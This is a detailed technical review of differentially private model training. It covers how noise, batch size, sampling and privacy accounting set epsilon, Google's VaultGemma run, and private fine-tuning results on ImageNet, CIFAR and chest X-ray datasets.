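Nobody trains a large network on 100 million people's data at every step. With small batches, random sampling adds its own protection. If σ is large enough, the separation between the two bell curves shrinks to about μ = q√k/σ. With N people in the dataset, the noise-batch ratio, σ divided by the batch size, is then

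√k/(N·μ)

The batch size does not appear in this expression. At the same ε, a batch of 1% of the data leaves the same noise on the average gradient as the full dataset would, with 1% of the computation. Random sampling therefore makes private training practical at scale.

The planning formula, which estimates ε from q√k/σ, works only while σ is large enough. Sander and colleagues varied σ while holding q√k/σ constant, so the formula gave the same ε throughout. The true ε was flat for σ above 2 but rose sharply below that, which they call a "privacy wall". They conclude that σ must be at least 0.5 for a meaningful ε.

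Epsilon rises sharply at low noise because sampling can hide whether a person was in a batch only if the noise makes batches with and without them look similar. In a step that includes the person, a typical update is e^(1/(2σ²)) times likelier than it would have been without them. That factor is 1.13 at σ = 2, 1.65 at σ = 1, 7.4 at σ = 0.5 and about 3,000 at σ = 0.25. If the person is in only 1% of batches, an attacker must discount this evidence heavily, because the update probably came from a batch without them. The factors then fall to about 1.001, 1.007, 1.06 and 31, in the same order. At σ = 0.25, a single step can therefore be strong evidence that the person is in the dataset, even at a 1% sampling rate.

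Sander and colleagues quote an approximation that includes this effect, μ ≈ q√(k(e^(1/σ²) − 1)). It implies that, at the same ε, a run with σ = 2 has about 7% more noise on its average gradient than a full-batch run. The excess is 31% at σ = 1, and at σ = 0.5 the noise is 3.7 times that of the full-batch run. The approximation underestimates ε when σ is small. For a single pass of 10,000 steps at σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it gives ε ≈ 0.3, while a precise accountant gives just under 2.

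A developer whose σ is below 2 should therefore double the batch size and σ together. The noise on the average gradient stays the same and ε falls sharply, but the computation doubles. Above σ = 4, halving both saves half the computation and barely changes ε. Sander and colleagues argue that this explains why the best results in the literature tended to use σ between 2 and 4. On ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs, they doubled the batch size from 16,384 to 32,768 and cut the steps from 72,000 to 18,000. ε barely moved, from 7.97 to 8.00, as the formula predicts, while accuracy rose from 36.1% to 39.2%.

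They also found that more data improved both privacy and accuracy for the same computation. They trained the same small image classifier on different portions of CIFAR-10, always with batches of 4,096, σ = 3 and 2,500 steps. With 5,000 images, ε was 150 and accuracy was 59.9%. With 25,000 images, ε was 13.7 and accuracy was 71.1%. With all 50,000, ε was 7.1 and accuracy was 74.0%. By the planning formula, the same settings would reach ε = 0.5 with roughly 700,000 images, about 14 times the full training set.

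### How low the noise can go

A developer might hope that an enormous dataset would make sampling so rare that hardly any noise is needed. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, prove that this is impossible under the standard definition. They consider one pass over shuffled data, split into M batches, and show that strong privacy requires

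σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

With 10,000 batches the limit is 0.23, and with a million it is 0.19, so multiplying the dataset by 100 at the same batch size lowers the limit by less than a fifth. They show that below the limit, ε is at least about 1 for these numbers of batches, so no amount of data will give ε = 0.5 there. They also show that the same limitation applies to random sampling, up to a constant factor.

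In their experiments, noise at the limit reduced accuracy substantially, which they describe as a bottleneck for private training. But the bound applies to σ, and accuracy depends more on σ divided by the batch size. A run with σ = 3 is far above the limit, but its average gradient can still have very little noise if each batch holds 100,000 examples. For a developer with plenty of data, the result is better read as setting a minimum batch size than as ruling out accurate private models.

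### What doubling each resource achieves

*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang et al., 2025) calculates how far the noise-batch ratio falls when ε, the batch size or the number of people doubles, with the number of steps fixed at 16,000. The calculation uses only privacy accounting and involves no particular model or dataset, so it should carry over to other kinds of machine learning.

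Doubling ε, the batch size or the number of people alone gave diminishing returns. Doubling the batch size together with either ε or the number of people reduced the noise steadily. Increasing ε and the number of people at a fixed batch size eventually had almost no effect on the noise.

The privacy wall explains this pattern. When batches are small, σ is already close to the lowest value that sampling can support, so a higher ε or a larger dataset cannot lower it much, and only a larger batch helps. Once batches are large enough to raise σ above the wall, the noise formula no longer depends on batch size, and only more people, a higher ε or fewer steps will reduce the noise.

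By the approximation above, training on data from 10 million people for 16,000 steps with batches of 50,000 requires σ of about 6.3 to reach ε = 0.5 at δ = 10⁻⁸. That is well above the range where privacy loss rises steeply as σ falls. Doubling the batch size would double the training compute and reduce the noise in the averaged gradient by less than 1%. Doubling the number of people would cut that noise by almost half, and so would relaxing ε to 1.

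Ponomareva and colleagues estimate that larger batches bring little further benefit beyond around N√(ε/k) examples, where N is the number of people in the dataset and k is the number of training steps. For 10 million people and 10,000 steps, that is about 71,000 examples at ε = 0.5 and 283,000 at ε = 8. A developer aiming for 0.5 therefore sooner reaches the point where more computation can't make up for having data from too few people.

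For developers who do have the data, the guide suggests a way to find the necessary batch size with little compute. They train with a small batch and increasing amounts of noise, and plot the model's quality against the noise-batch ratio. The plot often has a "knee", below which noise barely affects quality. They then use the accountant to find a batch size and σ that achieve the ratio at the knee for the target ε, and only the final run needs the large batch.

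The method assumes that two runs with the same noise-batch ratio produce equally good models, which is only roughly true. Sander and colleagues found that this assumption held well on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet accuracy fell slowly as the batch grew. McKenna and colleagues also found, in a small language model, that smaller batches performed better at the same ratio when the noise was substantial. Predictions from small runs may therefore be somewhat optimistic.

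### How much the accounting changes

The guarantee a developer can claim also depends on the accounting method used to calculate ε. For a single pass over a million examples, the guide reports ε = 1.2 with the older method and 0.59 with the newer one. The same model would miss the top tier under the older method and qualify under the newer one, although it leaks the same information in both cases.

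The older method, Rényi accounting, descends from the moments accountant. It summarises the privacy loss by its moments and then converts them into an ε, which loses some precision. The newer method numerically tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss.

Approximate formulas can err in the other direction and understate ε. For a hundred passes over the same data, the approximation with e^(1/σ²) gives an ε of about 4.5, close to the newer accountant's 4.62. For one pass it gives only 0.37, which is far too low. Such formulas are suitable for choosing a batch size, but any published ε should come from a proper accountant.

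### Tuning that the budget leaves out

Even an exact accountant counts only the privacy loss of the run it is given. Before the final run, developers usually train many models on the same data to choose the learning rate, clipping norm and other settings, and each of those runs can leak information through its influence on these choices.

Sander and colleagues state that they follow the standard practice of leaving this hyperparameter search out of the privacy budget. In theory every run should count toward the budget, but researchers assume that a handful of chosen settings contains too little information to expose anyone. This is plausible for one learning rate picked from six candidates, but it isn't part of the formal guarantee.

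If a developer trains ten models at ε = 0.5 each, with δ = 10⁻⁸, and counts the privacy loss from all of them, the exact Gaussian formula gives a total of ε ≈ 1.7. For a hundred models, the total is about 5.9. These totals assume that every model is published, so they overstate the leakage when only the best one is released. Liu and Talwar proposed a sound method of accounting for that selection in 2019. Sander and colleagues mention the method but do not use it.

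Tuning that saves compute can make the omission larger. To avoid repeating a run that took four days on 32 processors, Sander and colleagues searched for settings with batches of 128 instead of 16,384 and scaled σ down in proportion. This keeps the noise on the average gradient the same, but it lowers σ from 2.5 to about 0.02, far beyond the privacy wall, so the exploratory runs had no meaningful privacy of their own. That does no harm on ImageNet, which is public. A developer with medical records would need to tune on a similar public dataset, as Sander and colleagues suggest, or accept that the reported ε covers only the final training run.

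### Shuffling reported as random sampling

The error can be much larger if the reported ε assumes random sampling but the software only shuffled the data. The standard analysis assumes Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently, whereas shuffling splits the data into batches of equal size. According to *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024), even state-of-the-art private implementations often have this mismatch.

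Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, measured the difference for one pass of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶.

| σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling | ε with a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 | about 11.00 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 | – |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling the data gave almost no more protection than processing it in a fixed order. A developer who reported an ε of 1.96 would have a model whose true ε is at least 10.99.

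Shuffling leaks more than Poisson sampling because its batches depend on each other. Chua and colleagues construct a dataset in which every example, except possibly the target, pushes the gradient in the same direction. Since all batches are the same size, the attacker knows what an ordinary batch should add up to and can look for one with a different sum. With Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary at random, and the attacker learns nothing about where the target is from batches that don't contain it.

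For ε near 0.5, the mismatch matters less at high noise than these figures might suggest, since the lower bound for shuffling at σ = 1.3 was only 0.26 after one pass. But the real value could be higher than the lower bound. A developer who shuffles and wants a guarantee that holds can ignore the benefit of shuffling and use the exact Gaussian formula with k as the number of passes. At δ = 10⁻⁸, ε = 0.5 then needs σ ≈ 10 for one pass and σ ≈ 31 for ten. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend reporting such a figure whenever the sampling assumption does not hold.

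The other solution is to sample as the analysis assumes. The same Google group showed in *Scalable DP-SGD* that this is practical for datasets too large to fit in memory. They used a distributed data-processing system to assign examples to batches at random, then padded small batches with blank examples and trimmed oversized ones so that every batch was the same size. The accountant adds a small correction to δ for the trimming.

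In tests on about 46 million advertising records, models trained with Poisson sampling were about as good as those trained on shuffled data at the same σ. When each method used the noise that its own analysis required, Poisson sampling produced better models at small ε, even though the analysis was deliberately generous to shuffling. Shuffling was slightly better only at large ε. A single pass with Poisson sampling leaves out about 37% of the examples, but this did not noticeably hurt the private models.

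Random allocation is a compromise that puts each example into one randomly chosen batch per pass, as shuffling does, but lets batch sizes vary. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) derives formulas that guarantee its privacy for one pass. In the paper's example with σ = 1, splitting 11.4 million examples into 1.14 million batches is enough to keep the sum of an attacker's false alarm and miss rates at 99% or more, where pure guessing would give 100%. Each batch then averages only ten examples, far too few to average out the noise in a large network. The requirement is also conservative, because the paper's numerical checks imply that the actual leakage at this setting is around twenty times smaller than the formula's bound.

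## Training large models from scratch with differential privacy

Balancing noise, batch size and data is hardest when training from scratch, because the model learns everything through noisy updates. The Google guide's warning that ε ≤ 1 is often infeasible for large models is based partly on results from 2021 and 2022, when researchers first tried to train large language and image models privately from random weights. Even at ε between 5 and 8, these models lost a good deal of accuracy.

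### The first attempts

BERT-Large is a language model with 340 million parameters that learns by filling in hidden words. Anil, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT*, trained it on 346 million short passages from Wikipedia and a collection of books, with one passage as the privacy unit. At ε = 5.36, it filled in 60.5% of the hidden words correctly. The model reaches about 70% without privacy, so the relative loss was about 14%.

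Batch size affected accuracy far more than ε did. With batches of 65,536 passages, raising ε from 1.08 to 10.6 increased accuracy from 33.2% to 42.85%. Runs with such small batches are close to the privacy wall, where a large change in ε has little effect on the noise (here it changed by a factor of about two). With ε fixed at 5.36, raising the batch size from about 33,000 passages to 2.1 million increased accuracy from 38.5% to 60.5%, but this took much more computation. The private run went through the whole dataset about 120 times, while ordinary training needs little more than one pass, so private training computed about 90 times as many gradients.

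By the formulas in the previous section, the same run at ε = 0.5 would probably need seven or eight times as much noise. Anil and colleagues had already used batches 32 times larger than anyone had reported for BERT without privacy, so they had little room to offset the extra noise by increasing the batch size further.

Anil and colleagues also found that noise can stall training for a reason unrelated to ε. Many layers in modern networks rescale their inputs, so multiplying a layer's weights by ten leaves its output unchanged but shrinks its gradient tenfold. Random noise steadily inflates the weights, which shrinks the gradients until the layer stops learning. They countered this with much stronger weight decay, a standard setting that pulls weights back towards zero. Some early failures of private training probably came from similar tuning problems.

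In *Training Text-to-Text Transformers with Privacy Guarantees*, Ponomareva, Bastings and Vassilvitskii (2022) trained the small version of T5, a language model that takes one text as input and produces another, on web text for 100,000 steps with batches of 8,192. They wrote that the drop in pretraining quality was not large, but the Google guide later put it at 34% for ε = 6.06. Their batches were 256 times smaller than the largest BERT batches, which may account for much of the difference between the T5 and BERT results. The private models still reached high accuracy on standard language tasks after ordinary, non-private fine-tuning.

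The T5 study also protected the tokenizer, which most other studies ignore. A tokenizer splits text into word pieces and is usually built from the training data, so rare names in the data can end up in its vocabulary. Ponomareva, Bastings and Vassilvitskii added noise to the word counts used to build the tokenizer, at an ε of 0.17, and found that this recovered part of the quality lost to private training.

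In image recognition the gap was wider. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) reached 32.4% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, with a type of network that gets about 76.8% without privacy. Sander and colleagues later raised the private figure to 39.2%, about half the non-private accuracy. ImageNet has 1.2 million images, which is very small by the standards of private training.

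De and colleagues also trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, reaching 81.4% accuracy at ε = 8, 73.5% at ε = 4, 65.9% at ε = 2 and 56.8% at ε = 1. Each halving of ε lowered accuracy by about eight or nine points, so accuracy would probably fall below 50% at ε = 0.5.

Large networks can be trained with differential privacy, but a given amount of noise harms them more, so developers need larger batches to compensate. DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so the total length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. Several researchers had concluded that big networks were inherently unsuited to private training. De and colleagues found the opposite on CIFAR-10, where a 40-layer network beat the previous private record of 71.7% accuracy by almost ten percentage points. They used large batches, replaced a common layer type that mixes information between examples,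 averaged each image's gradient over several altered copies before clipping it, and averaged the weights over the course of training.

### How large a private model should be

A developer with limited computing power has to decide how to divide it between a larger model and larger batches or more steps. To study this choice, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, each double the last, and also without noise. All runs used batches of only 1,024, because the experiment set the noise-batch ratio directly. They then used a privacy accountant to find the combinations of ε, number of people, batch size and number of steps that would produce each ratio. This let them predict the loss (the model's average prediction error) of a run with a batch of a million without training one.

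Their measure of training cost is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × batch size × sequence length × steps

With a fixed amount of compute, doubling a model's size halves the number of examples it can process. In private training, fewer examples per step mean a higher noise-batch ratio, and each extra weight also receives noise. The best private model is therefore much smaller than the best ordinary one. McKenna and colleagues found that the optimal size for 10²² training operations was around 100 million parameters with privacy and about 10 billion without. For ε between 1 and 10, a good private run typically processes 1,000 to 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual rule of 20 for ordinary training.

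Relaxing ε does not make the rules for non-private training apply again. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection, the best configuration looked more like the one for ε = 1 than the one for non-private training. Much of the disadvantage of private training therefore comes from using DP-SGD at all.

Copying settings from ordinary training is especially wasteful. In one comparison, where every run used data from 10 million people, McKenna and colleagues trained a 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, roughly what non-private rules would recommend. It performed very poorly at most values of ε. A well-chosen configuration matched the best of three such baselines with a fifth of the computation. Poor results at ε ≤ 1 from one configuration copied from ordinary training are therefore weak evidence that ε ≤ 1 is infeasible.

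With differential privacy, more computation eventually stops helping, which does not happen in ordinary training at the scales anyone has tried. With 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss stopped improving at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. Each person contributes one sequence of 512 tokens, so that much computation is enough for about three passes over the data. Beyond that point, only more people or a larger ε would help. At small ε, the noise formula depends on the product of ε and the number of people, so training the same model at ε = 0.5 would require about 200 million people.

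For a model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggest collecting data from a billion people and training with a "generous" ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations. Non-private rules would allow about 20 billion parameters from two billion examples. McKenna and colleagues give no figure for smaller ε, but the noise formulas in the previous section imply that ε = 0.5 would take between two and five billion people, depending on the number of steps. No organisation has data from that many people that it is free to use.

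These results come from one family of models, trained to fill in hidden words on one dataset of about 3.3 billion words. The loss curves might have a different shape for models that generate text, but the estimate was soon tested directly.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it trained with differential privacy from the first step. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives the settings.

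| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Privacy guarantee | ε ≤ 2, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Privacy unit | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Adjacency | zero-out |
| Training data | 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and science articles |
| Average batch | 517,989 sequences |
| Steps | 100,000 |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |

By the formula above, this run took about 3 × 10²³ operations. It used around 53,000 tokens per parameter, more than 2,500 times the usual ratio for ordinary training. Google trained the model on 2,048 of its TPUv6e chips. The team shortened sequences to 1,024 tokens to make room for larger batches, and used its own version of the scaling laws to choose the batch size and number of steps. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that the approach carries over from hidden-word models to text-generating models, at least at this size.

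Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, a blog post announcing the model, write that they began with uniform batches and then switched to Poisson sampling, using the padding and trimming method from *Scalable DP-SGD*. The published ε therefore does not depend on treating shuffled data as random samples. The hardware processed 524,288 sequences at a time, about 6,300 more than the average batch. Batch size varied with a standard deviation of only about 720, so the software almost never had to trim a batch, and padding made up less than 2% of each processed batch.

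The team compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and VaultGemma's scores match those in Google's model card.

| Benchmark | Task | Random guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | easier school science questions | about 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
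| ARC-Challenge | harder school science questions | about 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a passage continues | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA | reasoning about social situations | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA | factual questions with no options given | near 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

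VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 on every benchmark, by three points on SocialIQA and by 28 on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall. Its score on the harder science questions is barely above guessing. VaultGemma and GPT-2 each lead on three of the six benchmarks they share. Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now gives results comparable to ordinary training from roughly five years earlier.

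That summary is fair for models of equal size, but neither comparison isolates the effect of privacy. VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older recipe, so part of its gap to Gemma 3 comes from other improvements made between the two generations. On the other hand, the scaling laws suggest that a developer with the same data and computation but no privacy constraint would train a model at least ten times larger, which would easily beat Gemma 3 1B. For a given amount of computation, the performance lost to privacy is therefore larger than the table shows.

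VaultGemma's ε ≤ 2 is a much stronger guarantee than any in the early results for models trained from scratch. Anil and colleagues trained a smaller model at an ε more than twice as large. VaultGemma still falls just outside the top tier of the Google guide.

### What ε = 0.5 would have cost VaultGemma

Google has not published a version at a smaller ε, but the settings above are enough to estimate how much more noise that would have required.

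The team does not state how many sequences it trained on. Developers commonly set δ to about 1 divided by the number of units, so a δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ suggests about 9 billion sequences. Cutting 13 trillion tokens into sequences of 1,024 would give 12.7 billion, so the order of magnitude is right. With 9 billion sequences, the sampling rate q is about 5.7 × 10⁻⁵, and training draws each sequence about 5.7 times on average over 100,000 steps.

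So few draws make the privacy calculation simple, because nearly all the risk comes from a single unlucky step. Suppose training draws Alice's sequence at some step. An attacker who knows her gradient looks at how far the noisy update moved in that direction, measured in clipping norms. Call this x. If her sequence is in the batch, x is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. If it is not, the mean is 0. The privacy loss from that step is

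L = ln(1 − q + q·e^((x − ½)/σ²))

As in the previous section, a small q weakens the evidence that x provides, so L is close to zero for most values of x. Only a very large x, caused by a rare noise value, reveals her participation.

For L to exceed 0.5 when σ = 0.75, x has to be about 6.3 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of roughly 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per draw. To get δ, we weight the probability of each such outcome by 1 − e^(ε − L), the share that lies beyond the ε bound, and multiply the total by 5.7 draws. Solving for the σ that gives δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ produces the following figures.

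| ε | σ needed | Noise compared with VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.7 times |
| 2 | 0.61 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.2 times |

These are this report's own rough estimates, and anyone planning a real run should confirm them with a privacy accountant. The method ignores the small leakage from the other steps, which matters more as ε shrinks. However, with the published σ of 0.614 and ε = 2, it gives δ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, close to the published 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the dataset had 12.7 billion sequences instead of 9 billion, ε = 0.5 would need a σ of only about 0.71.

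On this estimate, VaultGemma could have reached ε = 0.5 with a little under a quarter more noise. In the previous section's full-batch table, going from ε = 2 to 0.5 took about 3.7 times as much noise. VaultGemma needs a much smaller increase because it trains close to the privacy wall, where a small increase in σ lowers ε sharply.

The team could have dealt with the extra noise by enlarging the batch by about a quarter, to roughly 650,000 sequences. This would keep the noise on the average gradient the same but require about a quarter more computation. Since the run already processed more than 5 × 10¹⁰ sequences, the increase would be expensive but not prohibitive. Alternatively, the team could have kept the batch size and accepted a slightly worse model. A 22% increase in noise is less than a third of the gap between neighbouring noise levels in McKenna and colleagues' experiments. The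 BERT results suggest it would still reduce accuracy, since roughly doubling the noise there lowered accuracy by almost ten points, though in a much noisier run.

The table also shows that Google would have gained little from a weaker guarantee. At ε = 8 with the same batch size, the noise falls by only 30%, so most of the gap between VaultGemma and a non-private model would remain. At this scale, most of that gap comes from training privately at all, and tightening the guarantee from ε = 2 to ε = 0.5 would add little to it.

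The amount of data makes this possible. BERT-Large trained on 346 million passages, using each about 120 times, so reaching ε = 0.5 would have required seven or eight times the noise. VaultGemma trained on about 26 times as many sequences, using each about six times. A developer with a few hundred million records should expect an increase in noise similar to BERT-Large's, whatever the size of the model.

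### What the guarantee covers

If VaultGemma were trained to ε = 0.5, the guarantee would still apply to each sequence rather than each person. A sequence of 1,024 tokens is about 750 words of English, and many people have written far more than that on the public web. Under group privacy, someone with ten sequences in the data has ε = 20 and δ ≈ 0.5 if each sequence has ε = 2, which amounts to no guarantee. If each sequence has ε = 0.5, the same person has ε = 5 and δ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is a real but moderate guarantee. The improvement looks modest for someone with one sequence, so the best argument for using the extra quarter of computation is the protection it gives people with many.

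Repeated documents weaken the protection in the same way. The team mixed its sources by weight, so a document could appear in the data up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources. The guarantee for a document that appears seven times is ε = 14 at VaultGemma's setting and 3.5 at the lower one, and it is weaker still if the team split the document across several sequences.

Sinha and McKenna write that if a fact appears in only one sequence, VaultGemma "essentially does not know that fact". This overstates the guarantee at ε = 2, which allows the probability of an answer to change by a factor of up to 7.4. At ε = 0.5 the factor would be 1.65, and the description would be more accurate. The team's own tests found no memorised text. Sinha and McKenna also say that the model can learn anything that many sequences contain. If fifty web pages repeat a rumour about a private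 person, no realistic ε per sequence keeps it out of the model.

They also say that user-level protection would be better wherever data map clearly to users. Web text has no such mapping, but customer messages do. For a company training on its customers' messages, the relevant estimate, which follows from McKenna and colleagues' work, is in billions of people. VaultGemma's result does not transfer to that case because it depended on having 9 billion privacy units.

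VaultGemma's ε also leaves out two steps that used data before training. The model shares a tokenizer with Google's other Gemma models, and that tokenizer is not differentially private. The team also filtered the data for personal information and unsafe content. Neither step is likely to reveal much about one page of text, but claiming that the whole model is private at ε = 2, or 0.5, would be slightly too strong. The T5 study shows that a private tokenizer is practical.

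### Work since VaultGemma

No privately pretrained model larger than VaultGemma appears to have come out by early December 2026. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026) still cites VaultGemma. Researchers have instead been looking for better ways to use each noisy gradient, which would improve model quality at any ε without changing the privacy calculation.

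Researchers have also tried to reduce the tuning that private training requires. In ordinary training, developers can find a good learning rate (the size of each training step) on a small model and carry it over to a large one using known scaling rules. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show why those rules fail under privacy. A gradient concentrates on a few directions in a layer's weights, while the added noise spreads over all of them and grows in total strength with the layer's width. If a developer scales the learning rate to the size of the whole noisy update, the useful part of the update shrinks as the model grows. Wang and colleagues instead keep each layer's ratio of noise to signal the same in the small and large models. They report that learning rates chosen this way match or beat individually tuned ones on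 image models and on GPT-2. For a run the size of VaultGemma, needing fewer trial runs would save a great deal of computation. It would also reduce the privacy loss from tuning on private data, which the reported ε leaves out.

Another candidate is the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Most developers use Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately. A newer rule, Muon, evens out the update across all the directions in a weight matrix, and it has done very well in ordinary training. Switching to Muon leaves ε unchanged because Muon only processes gradients that are already noisy. There is also a theoretical reason to try it. Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* that clipping mainly shrinks the average gradient without turning it much, and Muon's update does not depend on the gradient's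 length.

The gains mostly disappeared in practice. Gaponov and colleagues trained a 30-million-parameter language model from scratch at ε = 8 per sequence. Without privacy, Muon beat Adam at every batch size. With privacy, Muon was slightly ahead at small batches, but Adam had the lowest loss overall, at 6.33 against Muon's 6.51 when each used its best batch size. All four private optimisers finished within 0.25 of each other. On CIFAR-10 images, private Muon was level with the others or slightly ahead at ε = 1, 5 and 8. The language results come from single runs, so the ranking could change, but they provide no evidence that an optimiser could make up for a several-fold increase in noise.

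Batch size mattered more. The best batch sizes were 1,024 to 4,096 sequences with privacy, compared with 32 to 64 without it. Anil and colleagues found the same pattern at a larger scale with BERT.

Even the best private loss in this study, 6.33, was poor. With that loss, the model was on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had about 560 equally likely options, compared with about 60 for the non-private model trained with Muon on batches of 1,024. The private model performed this poorly even with an ε four times as large as VaultGemma's, but it had only 586,000 training sequences, about 15,000 times fewer.

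## Fine-tuning large pretrained models at small epsilon

Few organisations could afford a training run like VaultGemma's. Most fine-tune a model that someone else has pretrained on public text or images, using a much smaller private dataset. If they fine-tune with DP-SGD, the ε they report covers only the private dataset. Image classifiers fine-tuned this way have come within three to five points of their non-private accuracy at ε = 0.5, but a language model that writes factual articles lost most of the benefit of fine-tuning even at ε = 8.

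### Why pretraining makes privacy cheaper

A network with random weights has to learn from noisy updates what an edge or a sentence looks like before it can learn anything about the task. A pretrained network already turns each image or text into useful features, so the private data only have to show how those features relate to the task, such as which patterns on an X-ray indicate fluid around the lungs.

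Because a pretrained network has less left to learn, training takes fewer steps and needs less noise at each one, since that noise scales with the square root of the number of steps. Sander and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier from scratch in 18,000 steps at ε = 8. By the formulas given earlier, ten steps on the full dataset at ε = 0.5 would leave less than a third as much noise on each average gradient and take about 2% of the computation.

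Fine-tuning can also leave most weights unchanged. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues, 2021) used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-16 correction has 32,000 weights instead of a million. Yu and colleagues reasoned that noise can then move the model only in the few directions the correction can express, whereas noise on every weight could erase what the model learned in pretraining. Their first results were consistent with this. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Base, a language model with 125 million weights, on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. At ε = 6.7, it scored 83.5% with LoRA and 53.1% when they trained every weight.

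However, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners*, found that training every weight works nearly as well with larger batches, higher learning rates and more precise arithmetic. With their settings the same model scored 83.2%. In *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (2022), training only the constants that each layer adds to its output gave 82.5% on MNLI at ε = 3, the same as training everything. The number of trainable weights therefore matters less than Yu and colleagues first thought. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning a good model changes it along only a few directions, but they describe this as an open question.

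Larger pretrained models also lose less accuracy when fine-tuned privately. At ε = 6.7, RoBERTa-Base lost 4.1 points on MNLI, while RoBERTa-Large, with 355 million weights, lost 2.4. When models are trained from scratch, by contrast, the best private model is much smaller than the best non-private one.

### Image classification

De and colleagues raised their ImageNet accuracy at ε = 8 from 32.4% to 86.7% by starting from a network pretrained on JFT-4B, Google's internal collection of four billion labelled web images, instead of from random weights. At ε = 0.5, accuracy was still 83.8%, compared with 88.5% for the same network without differential privacy. Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) repeated this with a network of 947 million weights and got 86.8% at ε = 1 (*Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*).

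Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*, did better at small ε by leaving the pretrained network untouched. They ran each image through it, kept the resulting list of features, and trained only a final layer that turns features into a score for each category. A least-squares fit of such a layer has an exact solution. The weights for category j are

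θⱼ = (Aⱼ + αG + λI)⁻¹ bⱼ

Here bⱼ is the sum of the features of all images in category j. Aⱼ, also a sum over those images, measures how their features vary together, and G is the same sum over the whole dataset. The developer chooses α and λ, and I is the identity matrix. The private data enter only through these sums, so the developer only needs to clip each image's features, add noise to each sum once, and solve the equation. Each image has one category, so it affects only bⱼ, Aⱼ and G for that category, and the noise does not grow with the number of categories. The more common method, logistic regression, uses every image to update the weights for all 1,000 ImageNet categories and repeats this over many noisy steps.

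The least-squares method scored 82.4% on ImageNet at ε = 0.01. A variant that reuses the noisy G to guide ten training steps scored 86.1% at ε = 0.5.

The privacy unit is one image in every row of the table. The ImageNet and CIFAR-100 rows give the percentage of correct answers. The last two rows, for chest X-ray datasets, give the AUC, which is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random image with a condition above a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50.

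| Task | Private images | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, De and colleagues | 1.3 million | 83.8 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| ImageNet, Berrada and colleagues | 1.3 million | – | 86.8 | 88.5 | 89.9 |
| ImageNet, Mehta and colleagues | 1.3 million | 86.1 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-100, Mehta and colleagues | 50,000 | 86.2 | 88.1 | 90.1 | 90.6 |
| CheXpert, Berrada and colleagues | 224,000 | – | 86.3 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
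| MIMIC-CXR, Berrada and colleagues | 377,000 | – | 76.4 | 79.5 | 81.1 |

The ImageNet results use δ = 8 × 10⁻⁷, which is about 1 divided by the number of images and so larger than is usually recommended. This makes little difference to ε. By the full-batch formula, tightening δ to 10⁻⁸ would raise an ε of 0.5 to about 0.6.

The X-ray results are closer to what a hospital would need. Berrada and colleagues pretrained that network on 14 million ordinary photographs, not medical images, yet fine-tuning it at ε = 1 lowered performance by only four to five points. At ε = 8, the model's accuracy gaps between age, sex and race groups were no larger than those of a non-private model, although earlier work had suggested that privacy would widen them.

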